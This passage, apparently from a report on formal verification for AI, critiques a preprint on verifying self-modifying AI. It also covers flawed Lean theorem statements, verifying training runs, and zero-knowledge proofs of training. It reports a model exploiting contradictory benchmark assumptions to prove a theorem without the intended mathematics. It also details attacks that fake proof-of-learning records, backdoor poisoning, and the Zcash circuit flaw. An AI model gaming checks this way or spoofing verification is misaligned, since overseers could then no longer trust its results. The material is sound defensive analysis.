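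The argument about finite computers has the same weakness. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that an exhaustive search can settle any fixed finite case, though it may take impossibly long. The preprint then uses Boris Trakhtenbrot's theorem that no algorithm can list all the logical statements that are true in every finite structure. But people can still prove particular statements of this kind, for example that a sorting program works on lists of every finite length.

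To study self-modification, the preprint uses a function Φ that turns each program x into a successor Φ(x). What the successor computes depends only on what x computes. Φ turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one. A program that never answers is unsafe, and so is its successor. The preprint correctly applies Rice's theorem to show that no algorithm can decide, for every x, whether x and Φ(x) are either both safe or both unsafe.

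The preprint concludes that no algorithm can predict whether a program already known to be safe will still be safe after the next modification, but its own example contradicts this. In the example, a program is safe if it returns an answer for every input, and Φ produces a successor that returns an answer for no input except possibly 0. Every successor is therefore unsafe, so the correct prediction for a program known to be safe is always "no", although no algorithm can decide in general whether the original program is safe.

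The preprint also concludes that a system can have a permanent certificate only if it eventually stops changing what it computes. Under the same definition of "safe", a different Φ shows that this is false. The successor first runs the old program on input 0. If the result is even, the successor runs the old program on the actual input and adds 2 to its answer. If the result is odd, the successor runs forever.

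This Φ meets the theorem's conditions, because it turns a program that always outputs 1 into one that never outputs anything. But if the first program always outputs 0, its first successor always outputs 2, the next always outputs 4, and so on. The successors never stop changing, and a short proof by induction shows that they are all safe.

The theorem about supervisors assumes that every supervisor also modifies itself in a way that can make it unsafe. Part of the justification is that a supervisor must be as capable as the system it supervises to represent everything the system might do. A proof checker doesn't need to be that capable, because it can check proofs it could never have found. It also doesn't need to modify itself, so the chain of supervisors can end with a fixed kernel. People still have to trust the kernel and assume that its logic is consistent.

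Another theorem covers verifiers that observe a system's behaviour on a finite set of inputs. For any such verifier, some system behaves well on exactly those inputs and badly on others. This is a fair criticism of testing. The preprint extends it to every verifier that finishes in finite time, on the grounds that none can inspect infinitely many inputs. But a finite proof can cover infinitely many inputs, as the proof about the doubling program does.

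The preprint's conclusion also depends on its definition of generality, which classes any system without unlimited self-modification as narrow. An AI that could do every human job but could not remove its own safety checker would therefore count as narrow.

In the preprint's discussion of practical methods, Gumbau Mezquita concedes that the self-modification theorem may not apply to a system limited to a small set of permitted changes, and that a verifier can stay fast if the AI has to attach a proof to each action. With these methods, the system must give up some improvements, or some safe actions whose proofs are too complex. The theorems show that no verifier can avoid such losses for every possible program, but they do not show how large the losses would be for a system designed to be provable.

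## Does the checked theorem match what was meant and what was run?

The checked theorem may not match what was meant or what was run. A correct kernel confirms only that the proof proves its formal statement. It takes separate evidence to show that the statement expresses what the author meant, and that the training run followed the procedure in the theorem.

### A robustness theorem that is true and useless

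Suppose a developer wants to prove in Lean that slight changes to the training data cannot spoil a model. Every feature of every example may change by less than 2/255, and the developer defines this limit as

r := 2 / 255

Unless told otherwise, Lean treats 2 and 255 as whole numbers. Whole-number division drops the remainder, so r is 0. The developer then defines T(D) as the set of all datasets D′ for which

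|x′ − x| < r, for every feature x in D and its counterpart x′ in D′

No absolute value is less than 0, so T(D) is empty and does not even contain D. The robustness theorem is

for every D′ in T(D), property P holds of A(D′, s)

This statement is now vacuously true for every training procedure and every P, because there is no D′ for which it could fail. The developer could prove both that the model classifies every scan correctly and that it classifies every scan wrongly, and the kernel would be right to accept either proof.

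If the developer had written ≤ instead of <, T(D) would contain only D. The theorem would then cover the original data but no corrupted version of it.

### Defects in published theorem statements

Mistakes like this are common. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) audited five widely used collections of Lean problems, in 13 versions with about 10,000 problems in total. The checking programs produced 4,833 findings and certified the defect in 398 of them, for example with a counterexample or by deriving a contradiction from the theorem's assumptions.

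Most of the other findings are warnings, such as a division with no visible guarantee that the divisor is nonzero. Of 55 sampled warnings that the team checked by hand, 42 pointed to real problems. The totals are not error rates, because several of the versions are copies of the same collection. Half of the 398 certified defects come from a single collection, ProverBench, which declared some facts as axioms that a prover can cite without proving anything.

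Some statements leave out part of the problem. One Olympiad question asks for a proof of an inequality and for the cases in which the two sides are equal, but a common Lean version omits the second part. Others go wrong because of Lean's conventions. One problem compares two sets of numbers, where a and b are positive whole numbers:

a² + 1 and b² − 4b + 5

Every number in the first set is also in the second. But in Lean, subtracting a larger whole number from a smaller one gives 0, so the second expression equals 5 for every b from 1 to 4. The second set is then missing 2, which makes the true statement false in Lean.

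An early version of a problem in CombiBench had contradictory assumptions. The problem concerns an endless repeating sequence of letters whose shortest period is N. The Lean version expressed "shortest" by requiring that no whole number below N be a period. In Lean, 0 counts as a period, because shifting a sequence by 0 places leaves it unchanged. The assumptions therefore implied that 0 both was and was not a period. A model used this contradiction to prove the theorem without doing the intended mathematics. The correct version applies this requirement only to whole numbers greater than 0 and less than N.

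These defects can raise or lower a prover's score. After Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 statements that had been impossible to prove, one prover's score on them rose from zero to three and another's from zero to two. But scores fell when they tested provers on a collection in which other researchers had strengthened statements that were too weak. An AI prover called Aristotle also solved one of Paul Erdős's problems in a weaker form than Erdős had intended. People noticed the error only because Aristotle's proof was trivial.

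### What lean-zip's proofs did not cover

A statement can be exactly what its author meant and still leave out something important. For example, the theorem for lean-zip, the AI-written compression program mentioned earlier, guarantees that the program can recover any data it has compressed, up to one gigabyte.

kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a security test of lean-zip. The tester removed the theorems and documentation, so that the AI agent doing the work would not know that the code had proofs, and had it look for crashes. The agent ran the program more than 105 million times on automatically varied inputs. It found no memory errors in the code that the proofs cover, which is impressive for this kind of software, but it found two bugs outside that code.

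One was in the part of lean-zip that opens ZIP archives, for which nobody had proved any theorems. A 156-byte file could be labeled as containing several exabytes of data. The program used that figure without checking it, tried to reserve that much memory and crashed. An attacker could use such files to shut down a service that relies on lean-zip. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers only data that lean-zip itself has compressed, and an attacker can send any file.

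The other bug was in Lean's runtime and affected every version of Lean 4 up to April 2026. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24 bytes, but it calculated this sum with 64 bits. For n = 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum wrapped around to 23, so a program could write far more data than the reserved memory could hold. Every compiled Lean program depends on this runtime, so a more complete specification of lean-zip would not have helped.

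### How to check a specification

Developers can test a specification much as they test a program. For the faulty T(D) above, they could try to prove three small facts:

- D belongs to T(D).
- A dataset in which one feature has changed by 1/255 belongs to T(D).
- A dataset in which one feature has changed by 3/255 does not.

The first test fails for the empty set, and the second also fails for the version with ≤. It also helps to try the theorem on a procedure that should not satisfy it, such as one that deliberately returns a useless model whenever the data differ from D. If the proof still succeeds, the statement is wrong. These tests take little effort and catch obvious errors, but they cover only the cases that someone thought to include.

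AI reviewers can look for differences in meaning between a formal statement and the original. Ammanamanchi and colleagues asked models to compare 92 Lean statements with the original problems and flag six types of error. GPT-5.2 found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its alarms were correct. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 87%, and 30% of its alarms were correct. Both did poorly at spotting Lean statements that misrepresented the original problem. Newer models may be better, but these results support using AI to choose which statements people should read and leaving the final decision to them.

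Another remedy is independent restatement, in which someone who has not seen the formal statement writes a new one from the plain-language description, and a prover tries to show that the two are equivalent. A second author would probably not repeat the mistake with 2/255, so the equivalence proof would fail and expose the mistake. Now that AI can write most such proofs, this check probably gives the most assurance for the effort of any available. It does not help when both authors overlook the same thing, such as an attacker who can reorder the data.

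Restatement works best when there is an authoritative text to compare it with. *Formally Verifying OpenVM's Keccak and SHA-2 Circuits* (Sun, 2026) describes how the company Axiom verified its implementations of two cryptographic functions against specifications based on US government standards. Nobody has published a comparable standard for robust training, let alone for harmless behaviour.

People still have to read the final statement and every definition it uses. This is usually far less work than reading the proof, but reviewers make mistakes. For example, Ammanamanchi and colleagues criticise the Lean version of an algebra exercise for omitting the assumption that a space is finite-dimensional, which they say the theorem requires. The Lean version does differ from the textbook, but the theorem is true without that assumption, because the required subspace exists in any dimension by the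 axiom of choice, which is one of Lean's three standard axioms.

### Did this training run produce this model?

Even a perfectly stated theorem about A(D, s) is useful only if the model θ that people receive is A(D, s). The developer might have added secret data, skipped steps or trained a different model. Repeating the whole run would show whether θ is A(D, s), but it takes as much compute as the original training.

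Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed checking only part of the run. The developer saves the parameters at regular intervals, say every k steps, and records which examples went into each batch. A verifier loads one of these checkpoints, θ_t, repeats the next k steps and compares the result, θ′_(t+k), with the developer's next checkpoint. The segment passes if

distance(θ_(t+k), θ′_(t+k)) < τ

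The tolerance τ is necessary because different hardware gives slightly different results. To save time, the verifier checks only the largest updates. Jia and colleagues argued that faking such a record would take at least as much computation as training.

*"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) describes an attack that exploits the tolerance τ. Suppose τ is 0.1 and an attacker has stolen a model whose parameters are at distance 10 from a plausible starting point. The attacker places checkpoints along the straight line between the two, dividing it into 101 equal segments, each slightly shorter than 0.1. The attacker then alters the training examples so that they produce almost no change in the parameters. When the verifier repeats a segment, the parameters hardly move, so they end up within 0.1 of the next checkpoint and the segment passes even though no real training took place.

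In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) found that a verifier could stop this attack by choosing a smaller k and τ. But they also built attacks that needed less computation and worked across different settings. They showed that checking only the largest updates lets an attacker control which steps the verifier sees. They concluded that a provably secure version of proof-of-learning would require solving open problems in learning theory.

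*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) added further checks that together caught all the attacks published by then. The same cycle of new attacks and new defenses led researchers to look for proofs against data poisoning. A backdoor may also need only a few poisoned examples, and a change that small can easily fall within the tolerance.

### Replaying training exactly

The verifier can't set τ to zero because computers don't all give identical results. As described earlier, graphics processors add numbers in different orders, which changes the rounding. Some chips also compute a × b + c with one rounding, while others use two. Apple's graphics processors replace extremely small numbers with 0, while Nvidia's keep them by default. The same random seed also produces different random numbers on different hardware.

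RepOps, a software library from the company Gensyn, removes these differences by fixing the order of operations and calculating each random number from the seed and the number's position. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) used it in *OPEN-1B* to train a language model with 1.6 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens. Anyone can download the data and checkpoints, repeat any of about 81,000 training steps on an ordinary computer, and compare the result bit for bit.

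Training on 48 graphics processors was about five times slower than with standard PyTorch, or nearly seven times slower counting the time spent recording a fingerprint of the model at every step. To keep the slowdown this small, the team used 8-bit arithmetic for much of the calculation, which made the model somewhat worse. With the usual 16-bit arithmetic on a single machine, RepOps was 12 times slower.

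No single auditor is likely to repeat the whole run, so Donaghy and colleagues propose sharing the work. Volunteers who coordinate need to check each step once, but if each picks a step at random, they need about 373,000 checks for a 99% chance of catching one particular false step.

Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, studied audits that check only a random sample of steps. The developer first commits to the full record by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of it, so that later changes would be detectable. Only then does the auditor choose the steps. If k of N steps are false and the auditor checks s of them, the chance of catching at least one is

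1 − C(N − k, s) / C(N, s)

where C(N, s) is the number of ways to choose s steps from N. With 10 checks in a run of 200 steps, this is 5% for one false step and 41% for ten. To reach 90% for a single false step, the auditor would have to check 180 of the 200.

Auditors can try to improve on random sampling by concentrating on steps where the reported error or update size looks unusual. In one set of tests, this made audits for altered learning rates 49% and 67% faster, but it made audits for skipped updates, which look less unusual, 38% slower. The researchers set the number of checks using knowledge of the attack that a real auditor would not have. Their replays were exact for all 2,100 steps tested, on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

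Exact replay confirms that the developer ran the stated program on the stated data, but the program may still be wrong. The faulty privacy software described in the first section, which added far too little noise, would have passed every replay. A training run on published data that contains harmful examples would also pass.

The developer may also have tried thousands of seeds and published the run with the most convenient result. Taking the seed from a public source of randomness after the developer has committed to the code and data would prevent this. It would also make the undetectable backdoors described earlier harder to plant, because they depend on tampering with the random numbers used in training.

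### Two trainers and a referee

A customer who pays for training can give the same job to two companies. If the two final models differ, *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud et al., 2025) describes a way to settle the dispute that requires very little work from the customer.

1. Both companies send fingerprints of their saved checkpoints, and the customer finds the first pair that differ.
2. The companies repeat the training between that checkpoint and the one before, saving more often, until they have narrowed the dispute to one training step.
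3. They send fingerprints of every operation within that step, and the customer finds the first one on which they disagree.
4. The customer carries out that operation, such as one matrix multiplication, and rejects the company that got it wrong.

The narrowing resembles the debate game described earlier, where a judge has to check only one step of a long calculation. If each round divides the disputed stretch into 20 parts, the companies repeat at most 1/20 + 1/400 + … of the training, or about 5%.

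The guarantee holds if at least one of the two companies is honest. If both submit the same false result, there is no dispute and the customer accepts it. Honest companies also have to get identical results, so they need RepOps. RepOps made training a one-billion-parameter model take 67% longer on one graphics processor and 374% longer on a cheaper one. Fine-tuning an eight-billion-parameter model took 126% longer, so hiring two companies to do it would cost about 4.5 times as much as doing it once without RepOps.

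### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

Replay requires showing the data and parameters to an auditor or a second company. A zero-knowledge proof keeps them secret, and the customer doesn't need a second company. The developer commits to the data and the starting parameters, then proves that training on that data from those starting parameters produced the new ones.

These proofs rely on the fact that checking a calculation can be much easier than doing it. Suppose someone claims that AB = C, where A, B and C are square matrices with n rows and whole-number entries, and all arithmetic is modulo a large prime p. The checker picks a random vector v and tests whether

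A(Bv) = Cv

If C does not equal AB, the test passes with probability at most 1/p. The test takes about 3n² multiplications, compared with n³ for computing AB in the usual way. For n = 4,096, that is about 50 million instead of 69 billion. Proof systems for neural networks use related random tests on hidden values. For functions that are hard to express as sums and products, these systems prove that each input-output pair appears in an agreed table.

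Verification is therefore fast, but producing the proof is slow because the developer has to commit to every intermediate value and the arithmetic modulo p does not suit AI chips. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving a single fine-tuning step for a seven-billion-parameter model used 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, which fits on one processor only because the program handles one layer at a time.

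*zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) could prove a training step in under a second for a network with 10 million parameters. Systems for language models now prove fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original parameters fixed. *VeriLoRA* (2025) proves every part of each step. Xia and colleagues report that this takes two to four minutes per step for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At four minutes each, 1,000 steps would take nearly three days. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 17 to 31 seconds per step, and a laptop can check the final proof in less than a fifth of a second.

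Proving that a large model's entire pretraining was correct still takes far too much computation, so *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proves the finished model's test performance instead. The developer commits to the model, an auditor then chooses test data, and the developer proves how well the model does on it. For a model with 13 billion parameters, proving the main operations took 131 seconds, however long the training had been. But the proof doesn't show how the developer trained the model, and a model with a backdoor could do equally well on the test.

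| Source | What it checks | Largest model | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donaghy and colleagues | Any step of a full pretraining run | 1.6 billion parameters | 5–7 times ordinary training |
| Arun and colleagues | Disputed steps, if one trainer is honest | 8 billion, fine-tuning | About 4.5 times, with two trainers |
| *VeriLoRA* | Every step, without revealing the data | 13 billion, fine-tuning | About 1,000 times |
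| Liang and colleagues | The finished model's score on chosen data | 13 billion | 131 seconds per test, for the main operations |

Existing zero-knowledge systems also convert the model's numbers to integers or fixed-point values before the proof. If the real run used ordinary floating-point arithmetic, the proof covers a slightly different calculation. For now, exact replay is more practical for anyone who can share the data.

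### A missing equation in Zcash

A zero-knowledge proof shows that hidden values satisfy a list of equations, which cryptographers call a circuit. If the list is incomplete, a valid proof can support a false claim.

This happened in Zcash, a digital currency that uses such proofs to keep payments private. In *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability*, Wilcox, McGee and Hornby (2026) disclosed that the circuit for Orchard, one part of the currency, had lacked a necessary equation since May 2022. Many expert cryptographers had missed the flaw before Hornby found it on 29 May 2026 with Anthropic's Opus 4.8, which had come out the day before.

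The faulty part of the circuit checks a multiplication that the computer carries out in many small steps. According to the GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-ww9q-8r59-xv46* (2026), the equations required every step to use the same starting value, but did not require that value to be the correct one. In ordinary numbers, this is like proving that 3 × 5 = 21 by using 7 in place of 5 in every step. The steps are consistent and 3 × 7 is 21, but no equation checks that the 7 matches the original 5.

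An attacker could have used this to spend the same money repeatedly or, in some circumstances, to steal other people's. Wilcox and colleagues say the counterfeiting could have been unlimited within Orchard. According to the advisory, a separate limit on how much money can leave Orchard protected the currency's total supply. There is no evidence that anyone exploited the flaw, but cryptography alone cannot show whether anyone did, because the proofs hide the values that would reveal an attack. Developers blocked Orchard payments on 1 June and restored them two days later with the missing equation in place. The security firm zkSecurity (2026) then spent a week auditing the code.

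A similar omission in a proof of training could let a developer commit to one dataset and train on another, and secrecy would make this just as hard to detect. Ordinary tests tend to miss such omissions because honest users supply correct values, and the system works correctly with those.

Theorem provers can rule out missing equations in a circuit. Axiom's Lean proofs do this by showing that any values satisfying its circuits' equations give the correct result. Wilcox and colleagues plan to have the Orchard circuit verified too. Sun points out that people still have to check the specification and the translation of the circuit into Lean. The specification for a circuit that proves training would have to describe the whole training step, including how the program rounds numbers and selects its data.
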